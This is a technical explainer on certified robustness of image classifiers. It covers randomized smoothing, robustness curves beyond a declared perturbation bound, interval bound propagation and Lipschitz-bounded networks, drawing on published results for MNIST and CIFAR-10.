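If "graceful" refers to the distance to the nearest error, the smoothed classifiers do a little better than the worst case, in which the prediction changes immediately outside the certified region. But they don't do well enough for a developer to treat the zone between R and 2R as safe. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still describes a notable gap between certified and measured robustness. It attributes the gap partly to the smoothness of the base classifier, which the standard certificate does not take into account, and partly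 to the statistics of vote counting.

### Why errors tend to be close

One explanation comes from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which argued that if a network misclassifies even a small share of noisy images, most of the other noisy images must lie near an error because of geometry alone.

Take an image x, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong. For a linear classifier, μ fixes the distance from x to the nearest error exactly:

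d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign makes d positive, since Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative when μ is below one half. With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, d is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image at this noise level is about 5.54 away from the original, more than 20 times as far.

Neural networks aren't linear, but a theorem about Gaussian noise gives a related result for all of them. Call the set of misclassified inputs E, and enlarge it by adding every input within distance t of it. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the least probability that the enlarged set can have under the noise:

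Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ).

A set with a flat boundary attains this minimum, and every other shape grows at least as fast. The expression reaches one half when t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so at least half of the noisy copies lie within that distance of an error. For any classifier with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is therefore at most 0.23.

This distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. At an error rate of one in a million, the limit is 0.48, only about twice the limit for a network that errs ten thousand times more often.

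Ford and colleagues' networks had no certificates, but the theorem applies to any set of errors, including a certified classifier's. If a certified classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, no method can prove that the prediction stays correct beyond a radius of 0.23 for more than half of those copies.

The formula −σΦ⁻¹(μ) also gives the certified radius R in smoothing, since with two classes and pA = 1 − μ it equals σΦ⁻¹(pA). In smoothing, R is a lower bound on the distance from x to the nearest input where the vote changes, while in the isoperimetric theorem it is an upper bound on the median distance from a noisy copy of x to the nearest error of the base network. These bounds are compatible because they apply to different classifiers and measure from different starting points. Both are reached when the boundary is flat.

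The different starting point is also the argument's weakness, because the theorem places errors near noisy copies, which are themselves far from the clean image. A network that classified every input within 5.71 of x correctly and every input farther away incorrectly would also misclassify about 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Most noisy copies would have an error nearby, as the theorem requires, but the error nearest to x would be 5.71 away, about 25 times the linear prediction.

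In 2019, Ford and colleagues found that real networks mostly don't look like that. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, they measured the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, and compared it with the distance from the clean image to the nearest error that a search could find. Most of the points were close to the linear prediction. The search stopped at an ℓ2 distance of 1, so the results don't include longer distances. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the prediction, with errors farther away than predicted.

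For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the linear formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest "poodle" error, and the search found one at 0.189. When the search allowed any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024. The rate of poodle errors in noise therefore gave a fair estimate of the distance to the nearest poodle error, but an error of another class was much closer.

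Ford and colleagues also searched for errors starting from the noisy copies, where the theorem does apply. For all five networks they tested, the median distance to an error was already close to the maximum the inequality allows. The errors could not have been much farther from the noisy images unless the networks had made fewer of them. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) had earlier found the same pattern on artificial data. Three networks trained to classify points on spheres had errors about as far away, on average, as their error rates permitted.

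It is difficult to reduce a network's error rate on noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images at σ = 0.15 until it classified 99.9% of them correctly, but it still misclassified 22.5% of noisy test images.

The explanation doesn't cover every network. An adversarially trained MNIST model resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one but did no better in noise, and Ford and colleagues treat it as a special case in which the linear picture doesn't hold. Nearby mistakes can also have sources other than error in noise. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) discusses a result that holds even for classifiers with no ordinary test error. It relates the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve under attack to the distance between the classes. Where small perturbations can make the images of two classes overlap,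 every classifier must misclassify some images within that perturbation size.

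## How fast does accuracy fall beyond the declared bound?

The distance from one image to its nearest error shows little about how many other images have errors at a similar distance. A developer who declares a bound ε also needs to know the network's accuracy over the whole test set at larger distances, such as 1.1ε or 2ε. In the published measurements, how fast accuracy falls depends heavily on the data. Accuracy under attack drops sharply on MNIST soon after perturbations exceed the bound used in training, but falls more steadily on CIFAR-10.

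### The robustness curve

For any perturbation size, some share of test images keeps the correct prediction under every perturbation up to that size. Plotting this worst-case accuracy against the size gives a robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed such curves as a way to study robustness without choosing a single ε. (They plotted the error, so their curves rise where the ones described here fall.)

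The accuracy curve follows from the distances in the previous section. Accuracy at ε is the share of images whose nearest error is farther away than ε. The curve never rises as ε grows, and it falls steeply where many images have their nearest errors at about the same distance.

Certified accuracy at a declared bound is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy at that bound, but it doesn't limit how fast accuracy falls beyond it. For example, two hypothetical networks, Slope and Cliff, could both have a worst-case accuracy of 80% at 8/255. For Slope, the inputs that make up this 80% have their nearest errors at distances spread evenly from 8/255 to 40/255, so accuracy falls by 2.5 percentage points per brightness level (1/255), to 77.5% at 9/255 and 60% at 16/255. For Cliff, these errors all lie between 8/255 and 9/255, so accuracy is zero at 9/255. A benchmark at 8/255 gives both networks the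 same result.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, constructed a similar pair on toy data. Under attack, one classifier makes no errors at perturbation size ε but gets every point wrong at 2ε, while the other gets half the points wrong at both sizes. They also proved that for any two disjoint sets of perturbation sizes, there are data and two classifiers such that one is more robust at every size in the first set and the other is more robust at every size in the second. Testing at a few sizes therefore can't show which classifier is more robust at the sizes in between.

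Few researchers had tested a range of perturbation sizes by then. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers from three recent machine learning conferences and found that 12 reported a single size, while only five covered sizes extensively. Three of those five analysed randomized smoothing, which produces a radius for each input and therefore a curve across sizes. The final drop in that curve, however, comes from the number of samples.

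For large networks, researchers can only bound the true accuracy curve, from above with attacks, which can miss errors, and from below with certificates. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps to increase the network's loss and pulls the image back into the allowed ball after each one. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows that PGD can miss errors even on a small network. For one handwritten 8 and an ℓ∞ bound of 0.1, 200 steps of PGD from each of ten starting points found no error, but an exhaustive search found an image in the same ball that the network classified as a 2.

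### Networks tested above their training bound

The best-known curves of accuracy against perturbation size come from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They trained networks on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Under the strongest attacks they ran directly against the networks at those bounds, accuracy was 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.8% and 87.3% on unaltered images.

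They then attacked the same networks with smaller and larger perturbations. For perturbations smaller than the training bound, accuracy was at least as high as at the bound. On MNIST it dropped sharply soon after 0.3, but they mention no such drop on CIFAR-10. Both curves come from attacks, and no part of either is certified. A stronger attack could therefore show that the MNIST drop starts earlier, but not later.

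In 2020, Risse and colleagues also used PGD to test five small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained in different ways. The table gives their results as accuracies.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Certified (Wong and Kolter's method) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins plus adversarial | 58% | 37% | 16% |
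| Large margins in two norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

The network trained for large margins on attacked images had a training bound of 2/255. Its accuracy under attack fell by 7 percentage points per brightness level between 1/255 and 4/255, and by about 5 points per level between 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, four times the training bound, it still classified 16% of the images correctly under attack. Average worst-case accuracy therefore declined gradually for this model, although it started from a low level, and three measurements can't rule out a short, steep drop between them.

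The adversarially trained network had the highest accuracy at 1/255 but the lowest of the four robust networks at 8/255. Over that range it lost 54 points, while the network with certified training lost 30. This comparison gives the most support to the idea that certified training helps beyond the bound. But it covers only one small network, whose accuracy would also appear to fall more slowly if the attack worked less well on it.

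On two other datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), Risse and colleagues found that the curve's slope changed at approximately 0.1 for networks trained for large margins at a bound of 0.1. They read this as a possible sign of overfitting to the bound. A network trained to push each decision boundary just past ε counts as fully robust at ε, even if the nearest errors lie immediately outside that bound. Risse and colleagues don't report a similar change in slope for the same method on CIFAR-10 or on German traffic signs.

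### Why MNIST has a cliff

Madry and colleagues' MNIST network was small enough for them to inspect its weights. The first layer has 32 filters, each of which normally combines a patch of neighbouring pixels. After adversarial training only three were in use, and each of these had a single weight that was not zero. Such a filter just rescales one pixel value x and applies a threshold:

ReLU(αx − β).

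Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.35. If an attacker raises a black background pixel from 0 to 0.3, the filter still outputs 0, so the perturbation has no effect on the rest of the network. At 0.4, the filter outputs 0.05. Most pixels in an MNIST image are background, and they all cross the threshold at the same perturbation size, so a small increase in ε can let through hundreds of altered pixels at once. The nearest errors for many images may therefore lie at similar distances, which is necessary for a sharp drop in accuracy.

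Madry and colleagues used the filters to explain robustness up to 0.3. Using them to explain the drop after 0.3 is an inference. It fits the lack of a reported sharp drop on CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs have no uniform black background to threshold. Thresholds can't be the whole mechanism, because when Madry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

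Part of the steep drop would occur with any classifier. As Madry and colleagues note, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must assign that grey image a single digit, which is correct for only about 10% of the MNIST test images, so every accuracy curve must fall to about that level by the time ε passes 0.5. If their network's accuracy at ε = 0.3 really is 89.3%, it must fall by about 79 points over the next 0.2, or roughly 4 points for every 0.01, compared with less than 10 points over the whole range from 0 to 0.3.

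That argument explains why accuracy has to fall steeply somewhere before 0.5, but not why it does so shortly after 0.3. It also doesn't explain the bend at 0.1 for the networks that Risse and colleagues tested, since 0.1 is far below the size at which images become indistinguishable. The training bound is the more likely cause of that bend.

The 10% ceiling also provides a check on attacks. *ReabsNet* (2017) tested Madry and colleagues' network with several attacks. Depending on the attack, the network withstood between 93% and 100% of attempts within 0.3, and between 15% and 100% within 0.6. Since no classifier can do much better than 10% at 0.6, even the strongest of these attacks missed some errors, and the weakest missed all of them. A robustness curve plotted from the weakest attack's results would have shown no sharp drop.

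Researchers also tried to keep accuracy high at larger perturbations by training with them. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) retrained the network at bounds from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that training did not succeed above 0.3. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) found that the loss on attacked training images stopped improving at bounds above about 0.35. This failure was inevitable above 0.5 but not between 0.3 and 0.5, because by 2018 Gowal and colleagues had adversarially trained a network at 0.4 that misclassified only 5.52% of test images under their attack at that bound.

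### Training beyond the bound

Gowal and colleagues also trained certified networks at larger bounds than they used for testing. Their method uses interval bound propagation during training to compute, for each image, a worst-case set of scores in which the correct class has its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. The training loss combines the ordinary loss with the loss on these worst-case scores. They found they had to raise the perturbation size slowly from zero to the training bound.

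The MNIST networks were trained at perturbation sizes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and each was tested at sizes up to 0.45. Training at 0.4 gave the best certified results for tests at 0.2 and 0.3, and training at 0.2 gave the best for tests at 0.1. The next table gives results for the network trained at 0.4. An exact solver with a time limit produced the certified figures, and any image it could not settle counts as an error. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the table's two columns.

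| Perturbation size (ℓ∞) | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no perturbation) | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 0.2 | 95.5% | 96.1% |
| 0.3 | 92.0% | 93.9% |
| 0.4 | 85.1% | 89.7% |

Suppose a developer declares a bound of 0.3 for this network. Its worst-case accuracy on this test set is at most 93.9% at 0.3 and at least 85.1% at 0.4, so it loses at most 8.8 points when the perturbation is a third larger than the declared bound. This gradual decline in average accuracy is proven only because Gowal and colleagues also verified the network at 0.4, which is in effect a second certificate.

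Beyond ε = 0.4 the decline can't stay gradual, because the network's worst-case accuracy must fall from at least 85.1% to about 10% by the time ε passes 0.5. That is a loss of about 75 points while ε grows by a quarter. Higher certified accuracy at 0.4 would make the drop steeper. On MNIST, therefore, training at a larger bound moves the steep drop away from the declared bound but can't remove it.

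Training with a larger bound also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, by an amount that depends on the method. On MNIST, interval training gave 98.9% accuracy on unaltered images at a bound of 0.2 and 98.3% at 0.4. With the certified training method of Wong and colleagues, accuracy fell from 98.9% at 0.1 to 96.8% at 0.2 and 86.5% at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, interval training gave 70.2% at 2/255 and 49.5% at 8/255. A developer who trains with a larger bound to get a safety margin beyond 2/255 on photographs could therefore lose a lot of accuracy on unaltered ones.

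Since 2018, certified training has improved more at small bounds than at large ones. Gowal and colleagues' 2018 method certified 50.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 32.0% at 8/255. The best figures in Mao and colleagues' 2025 benchmark were 64.4% at 2/255 and about 35% at 8/255.

Benchmark results like these don't show how one network's accuracy falls as perturbations grow, because the best network at one bound may not be the best at another. In Gowal and colleagues' plots, bold lines show the best result from any training bound at each perturbation size in testing, and faint lines show the individual networks. A bold line can be smooth even if each network's accuracy drops steeply, so only the faint lines show what would happen to a deployed network.

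### When is a changed prediction an error?

Every curve so far assumes that the original label stays correct throughout the ball. This is plainly false at a bound of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image uniform grey, and it becomes doubtful well before that. With an ℓ∞ bound of 0.4, an attacker can darken white ink from 1.0 to 0.6 and brighten black background from 0 to 0.4, which shrinks the contrast from 1.0 to 0.2. The attacker can also do this to only part of a digit, so people may disagree about which digit the result shows.

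The ℓ2 norm allows a different kind of ambiguity. Madry and colleagues found that their MNIST network kept "quite good" accuracy under ℓ2 attacks up to a size of 4.5, and remarked that perturbations this large could confuse a person. A perturbation of that size can turn 20 black pixels completely white, since the square root of 20 is about 4.47, and 20 pixels can make a short stroke. If an added stroke turns a 1 into a 7, a network that still outputs "1" is wrong, but a robustness test counts that output as correct.

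A certificate can guarantee a mistake of this kind. If a verified region contains both a 1 and an image that people would call a 7, the classifier gives both the same label and must be wrong about at least one. Extending a certified bound to cover such images improves the reported robustness even though it makes the classifier worse.

In the opposite case, the prediction changes and a person would accept the new answer. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens when a verifier reports an error, using α,β-CROWN on networks from the verification contests. For a small MNIST network at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.03, the verifier found counterexamples for 695 of 993 images, certified 294 and ran out of time on four. In one example, the altered image of a 0 also looks like a 6, and the network classifies it as a 6.

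Nobody could inspect every counterexample from every network, so the researchers used nine other classifiers in place of a human expert and accepted any label on which at least three agreed. By this test, 48 of the 695 counterexamples from one network were acceptable (6.9%). When the researchers checked that network's results by hand, they accepted some counterexamples the test had rejected and rejected some it had accepted, for a total of 79 acceptable counterexamples (11.4%). The paper's headline figure of 12.86% doesn't match its own counts. For a CIFAR-10 network at 0.03, the manual count was 35 of 615 (5.7%).

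Those percentages overstate how much the ambiguity lowers worst-case accuracy, because an image with one acceptable counterexample may also have an unacceptable one nearby. Afzal and colleagues tested this by having the verifier search for an altered image whose predicted label was not among those the panel accepted for the original. For the same MNIST network, the verifier certified 307 images instead of 294. It still found counterexamples for 682, and the researchers themselves judged only 22 of these acceptable. So if the panel's labels are right, ambiguity accounts for 13 to 35 of the 993 images, or at most 3.5%, and nearly all the measured fragility at this small bound was genuine.

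For all three MNIST networks, the panel accepted a smaller share of counterexamples at 0.05 than at 0.03. Afzal and colleagues covered only a narrow range, however, and the share may well be higher at 0.3 or 0.4, where perturbations can change much more of a digit. The panel also consists of neural networks, which an altered image may fool as well.

In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) redefined robustness so that some changes of prediction no longer count as failures. They reasoned that confusing a leopard with a jaguar is more understandable than many other mistakes, and that the choice of label may be arbitrary when a photograph contains two subjects. They call a network top-k robust at an input if the same k classes score highest throughout the ball, in any order.

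For example, suppose a network gives leopard a score of 10, jaguar 9.5 and lorry 3, and no difference between two scores can change by more than 2 within ε. Jaguar can overtake leopard, so the network isn't locally robust in the ordinary sense. But it is top-2 robust, because lorry can't overtake either of them and the network's answer within ε is always leopard or jaguar.

An input can be robust in the ordinary sense without being top-2 robust. If the scores for three classes were 10, 5 and 4.9, the leading class would be safe, but the other two could swap places and change the top-2 set. Leino and Fredrikson therefore define relaxed top-K robustness, which requires the network to be top-k robust for at least one k from 1 to K. Any input that is robust in the ordinary sense also meets this requirement.

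This definition would still allow a pair such as leopard and lorry if those two classes scored highest. Affinity robustness excludes such pairs by having the developer list in advance which groups of classes may appear together and requiring the unchanging set to fit inside one of these groups. The CIFAR-100 dataset comes with 20 groups of five related classes. For satellite images, Leino and Fredrikson suggest grouping classes that naturally occur in the same picture, such as highways and pastures.

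Leino and Fredrikson certify both properties with the Lipschitz method described earlier, comparing each class in the leading set with every class outside it. They report that networks trained for the relaxed properties rejected fewer inputs and reached higher certified accuracy on suitable tasks than networks held to the standard definition.

A network's robustness curve under a relaxed definition never lies below its ordinary curve, because every input that passes the strict test also passes the relaxed one. If the relaxed curve stays high where the ordinary one drops, most predictions that change just past the bound move to related classes, which a developer may be able to tolerate. If both curves drop together, the new predictions fall outside the accepted groups of classes. A developer would have to measure both curves beyond the bound to find out which happens.

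## What does a global Lipschitz bound guarantee outside the region?

A developer can measure how a network behaves beyond the declared bound, or build the network so that its scores provably change slowly everywhere. The second approach needs a global Lipschitz constant, which holds at every input, so its guarantee continues past the edge of the verified region. However, this guarantee limits only how fast the score can get worse, and the predicted class can still change beyond the certified radius.

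### The margin bound

Let m be the margin at an input x, and let K be a Lipschitz constant for the margin. Moving the input by a distance r changes the margin by at most Kr, so at any point at distance r

margin ≥ m − Kr.

After the move, "margin" still means the score of the class predicted at x minus the highest score of any other class, so it turns negative when another class scores higher.

With m = 1.2 and K = 2, the bound reaches zero at r = 0.6, which is the certified radius. At r = 0.9 the bound is −0.6, so the original class may trail by up to 0.6 or may still be well ahead. A sudden collapse is impossible with K = 2, because a network as steep as the earlier one with k = 1000 has a K of at least 1,000.

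An error just outside the region must also have a small margin. At r = 0.7, no wrong class can lead by more than 0.2. A wrong class can't lead by as much as the right one did at x until twice the certified radius, where the bound is −m.

Under the ℓ2 norm, K is at most L√2, the divisor in the earlier radius formula. *Lipschitz Thinking* and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also state the radius for other norms. For ℓ∞, the factor is 2 instead of √2.

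Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 photograph for two networks. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, started with a margin of 10.2 and lost it all within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, an average drop of nearly 150 per unit of distance. The other network had a Lipschitz bound L of 1, so its margin could fall by at most √2 per unit. Its certified radius was about 0.24, which implies a starting margin of only about 0.34. That radius is more than three times the distance within which ResNet-56 lost its margin.

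A global K also gives a lower limit on the whole robustness curve. Running the network once on each test image gives its m, and the certified accuracy at r is the share of images that are correctly classified with m above Kr. The developer can compute this for any r, including sizes beyond the declared bound, without running a verifier again.

### The probability floor for smoothing

Randomized smoothing has a similar bound, even if the base network has no useful Lipschitz constant. As Brau and colleagues explain, if p is class A's share of the noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ whatever the base classifier is. The worst-case share from Cohen and colleagues' proof is therefore a floor at every distance r, including distances beyond the certified radius:

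Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).

The next table uses σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.977, for which Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 2. With two classes, the certified radius is 0.5.

| Distance r | Lowest possible share for class A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 |

The lower bound on class A's share of the vote doesn't jump at the edge of the region, but it falls quickly there. At 1.5 times the radius, class A may have only 16% of the vote. At twice the radius, the bound is 1 − pA, so the split between class A and the other classes may be the reverse of the split at x.

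With more than two classes, a class can still win with less than half the vote. The runner-up's share at distance r is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ), where pB is its share at x. If no other class has more than 0.1% of the vote at x, none can have more than about 25% at distance 0.6, and class A still wins with at least 34%. Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a certified radius of 0.64 here.

Stronger noise makes the floor fall more slowly with distance. With σ = 0.5 and the same pA, class A would keep at least 69% of the vote at distance 0.75. But the base classifier usually makes more mistakes under stronger noise, so pA would probably be lower.

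### Computing K

For smoothing, σ sets the Lipschitz constant. For an ordinary network, the constant has to be computed, usually by multiplying the constants of the layers. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. Under the ℓ2 norm, a linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so its constant is 1.

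This product is often far too large, because different layers stretch different directions. Suppose the first layer multiplies x₁ by 3 and x₂ by 1/3, and after a ReLU the second layer adds a third of the first result to three times the second. The layer norms are 3 and about 3.02, which gives a product of about 9.06. For positive inputs the network just computes x₁ + x₂, whose Lipschitz constant is √2, or about 1.41, and the slope is no steeper anywhere else, so the product is more than six times too large. These errors multiply in a deep network. Overestimating by a factor of two at each of ten stages makes K about a thousand times too large and the certified radius about a thousand times too small.

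Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, argued that the weakness lies in this method of calculation, not in global constants themselves. They proved that if any two training images from different classes are more than c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies every training image correctly, and no perturbation shorter than c/2 changes an image's classification. The function has a cone of height 1 over each image of one class and an upside-down cone under each image of the other, and each cone reaches zero at distance c/2 from its image.

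For 95% of the images, the nearest image of another class was at least 4.06 away in the ℓ2 norm on MNIST and 4.58 away on CIFAR-10. In principle, one could therefore certify radii above 2 for these images, whereas researchers usually test Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, or 0.14. Huster and colleagues expected the cone function to generalise poorly. Its score is exactly zero outside the cones, so it gives no basis for choosing a class at an input outside every training image's ball.

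They also proved that, under the ℓ∞ norm, any ReLU network that computes |x| has a product of layer norms of at least 2, even though the slope of |x| is never steeper than 1. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) reaches this minimum, since its first layer has a norm of 1 and its second a norm of 2.

Their proof adds up all the changes in a function's slope along a line, plus the steepness at the two far ends. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 at zero and has size 1 at each end, for a total of 4. If a network's layer norms multiply to k, this total can't exceed 2k, so k must be at least 2. Additional bends make the problem worse. A zigzag with n corners, whose slope alternates between 1 and −1, has a total of 2n + 2, so the product must be at least n + 1 although the true constant is still 1. With nine corners, the certified radius would be at most a tenth of what the true constant allows. (Huster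 and colleagues also claim a limit for the ℓ2 norm, but the inequality they cite for it is false for some matrices.)

A 2018 study trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalised the product of its norms. The penalty enlarged the certified region, but heavier penalties lowered accuracy on unaltered images and eventually stopped enlarging the region. Adding layers helped little. The certificates were about as weak on training images as on new ones, which suggests that the weakness came from the penalty making the networks too inflexible to fit the data, rather than from memorisation.

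A tighter method bounds two layers together by finding the steepest slope over every on/off combination of the ReLUs between them. For |x| it gives the correct value, 1. But it also counts combinations that no input can produce, and Huster and colleagues built another function for which it gives 2 instead of 1. Many accurate methods need semidefinite programs, optimisation problems that take a lot of computation for large networks. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) splits one such program into smaller constraints on individual layers, and reports much better bounds at competitive accuracy.

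### Training networks for a small K

In 2021, Leino and colleagues showed that even the simple product of norms can work well if the network learns to keep it small. In their networks, the extra output for abstaining has a score equal to the runner-up's score plus the most the margin could shrink within distance ε. During training, an image therefore counts as an error unless the correct class wins by enough to be certified. Unnecessary steepness raises K and makes certification harder, so training discourages it.

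Their networks certified more images than the best earlier deterministic methods they were compared with. They certified 62.8% of MNIST images at an ℓ2 bound of 1.58, against 47.9% for the best earlier method, and 58.4% of CIFAR-10 images at a bound of 36/255, against 51.3%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images, they certified 22.4%, against 20.1%. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds, compared with over ten hours for randomized smoothing.

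Training also made the bound more accurate. For CIFAR-10, the product of norms gave a bound of 15.8, and a search for the steepest slope anywhere found 11.0, about 70% of the bound. The search reached 83% of the bound for MNIST and 47% for Tiny-ImageNet. If the CIFAR-10 network's true constant were 11.0, certified accuracy would rise from 58% to 64%, so some images that failed certification may have been robust. The network classified 69.2% of the images correctly under a standard attack, which puts its true worst-case accuracy between 58.4% and 69.2%.

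The published code later turned out to have flaws. Brau and colleagues recount a demonstration in which it certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. They also warn about the power method, a common way to estimate a spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping it too early makes K too small and every radius too large. Gram iteration avoids this problem because it approaches the norm from above.

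### Global and local bounds

A local Lipschitz constant limits the slope only within a given ball, so it is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller. For the same CIFAR-10 network, the steepest slope a search found within 36/255 of a test image averaged 3.7, compared with the global bound of 15.8. Tighter bounds are useful for certification, but local ones take more memory and must be recomputed for every new input.

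Leino and colleagues proved that local bounds have no advantage in principle. If a classifier has certificates of radius ε, based on local constants, for a finite set of points, then another classifier gives the same predictions on those points and has a global constant that certifies all of them. In the proof, certified points with different classes must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their balls would meet at a point with two predictions. The new classifier's decision boundary lies midway between neighbouring points of different classes, and its score is the distance to that boundary. This score has the same maximum slope everywhere, so its local and global constants are equal.

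This theorem doesn't show that training will find such a classifier. It also guarantees agreement only on the chosen points, so the two classifiers may give different predictions just outside the certified balls, or anywhere else. In practice, though, the globally bounded networks did better than a rival method that certified 51.3% of CIFAR-10 images using local bounds during both training and certification.

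Another drawback of a local bound is that it stops applying at the edge of its own ball. It can still improve the guarantee beyond that edge if a global bound covers the remaining distance. Suppose the margin at x is 1.2, the global constant is 2, and the local constant within distance 1 is also 1. The margin at distance 1 is then at least 0.2. Beyond that distance the global constant applies, so the margin can't reach zero before distance 1.1 and is at least −0.2 at distance 1.2. The global constant alone would give a certified radius of 0.6 and a lower bound of −1.2 at distance 1.2.

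### The trouble with corners

Even if K is exact, a certificate can end well before the nearest error. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) explains why with geometry. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their decision boundaries consist of flat pieces that meet at corners. The points at a fixed distance from a corner form a curve. But a Lipschitz certificate depends on the score, and points with equal scores also lie on flat pieces, which cannot follow that curve.

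Suppose a classifier with two inputs predicts "positive" if either is above zero, and its score is the larger of the two. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. At the point (1, 1) the score is 1, so the certified radius is 1, but the nearest point on the boundary is (0, 0), about 1.41 away. With d inputs, the score at (1, 1, …, 1) is still 1, but the distance to the boundary is √d. If the classifier used all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image in this way, the distance would be about 55 times the certified radius.

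Such points make up most of the space near a high-dimensional corner. Leino considered a cube with sides of length ε next to the corner, in which the method can't certify any point at radius ε. In ten dimensions, only about 0.25% of that cube lies within ε of the boundary. This thought experiment doesn't show how often real test images lie near such corners.

A network can approximate a smooth curve with many short straight pieces, but this takes more neurons. Leino built a two-dimensional dataset that a network with two hidden neurons could separate with the largest possible distance on both sides. Certifying nearly all of the points took 200 hidden neurons. With 20, the trained network made the corner less sharp and still missed some points. Leino therefore recommended smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs and other piecewise-linear ones.

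Certificates can be exact if the functions don't have to be piecewise linear. Leino proved that for every decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, some Lipschitz function has the same boundary and gives each point a certified radius equal to its true distance from the nearest error. A function does this if its score at each point equals that distance. The nearest error would then lie right at the edge of the certified region, as it does for a linear classifier.

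### The strongest Lipschitz models of 2025 and 2026

The largest networks with Lipschitz certificates appear to be the one- and two-billion-parameter LipNeXt models that Hu and colleagues trained in 2026. Their weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each matrix has a norm of exactly 1, and so does any product of them. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, the network shifts some of its values sideways or up and down, which also leaves the vector's length unchanged.

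The table compares CIFAR-10 networks from Hu and colleagues' benchmark. AOL (2022) and BRONet (2025) are earlier Lipschitz designs. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three ℓ2 distances.

| Network | Parameters | Unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
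| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Suppose a developer declares a bound of 36/255 for the largest of these networks. Its worst-case accuracy on the test set is at most 92.7% at that bound and at least 68.6% at twice the bound, so doubling the perturbation lowers it by at most 24.1 points. This limit on the drop in average worst-case accuracy is proven and requires no second verification. The distances are small in absolute terms, since even 108/255 is only 0.42.

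AOL has the lowest accuracy on unaltered images in the table and the slowest decline. It loses 22.6 points between zero and 108/255, while the largest LipNeXt loses 36.9. Without the generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its accuracy on unaltered images by 3.5 points but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6. Hu and colleagues attribute losses of this kind to overfitting on a small dataset, and generated images helped. Still, a larger model can be more accurate on unaltered images and have weaker guarantees against larger perturbations.

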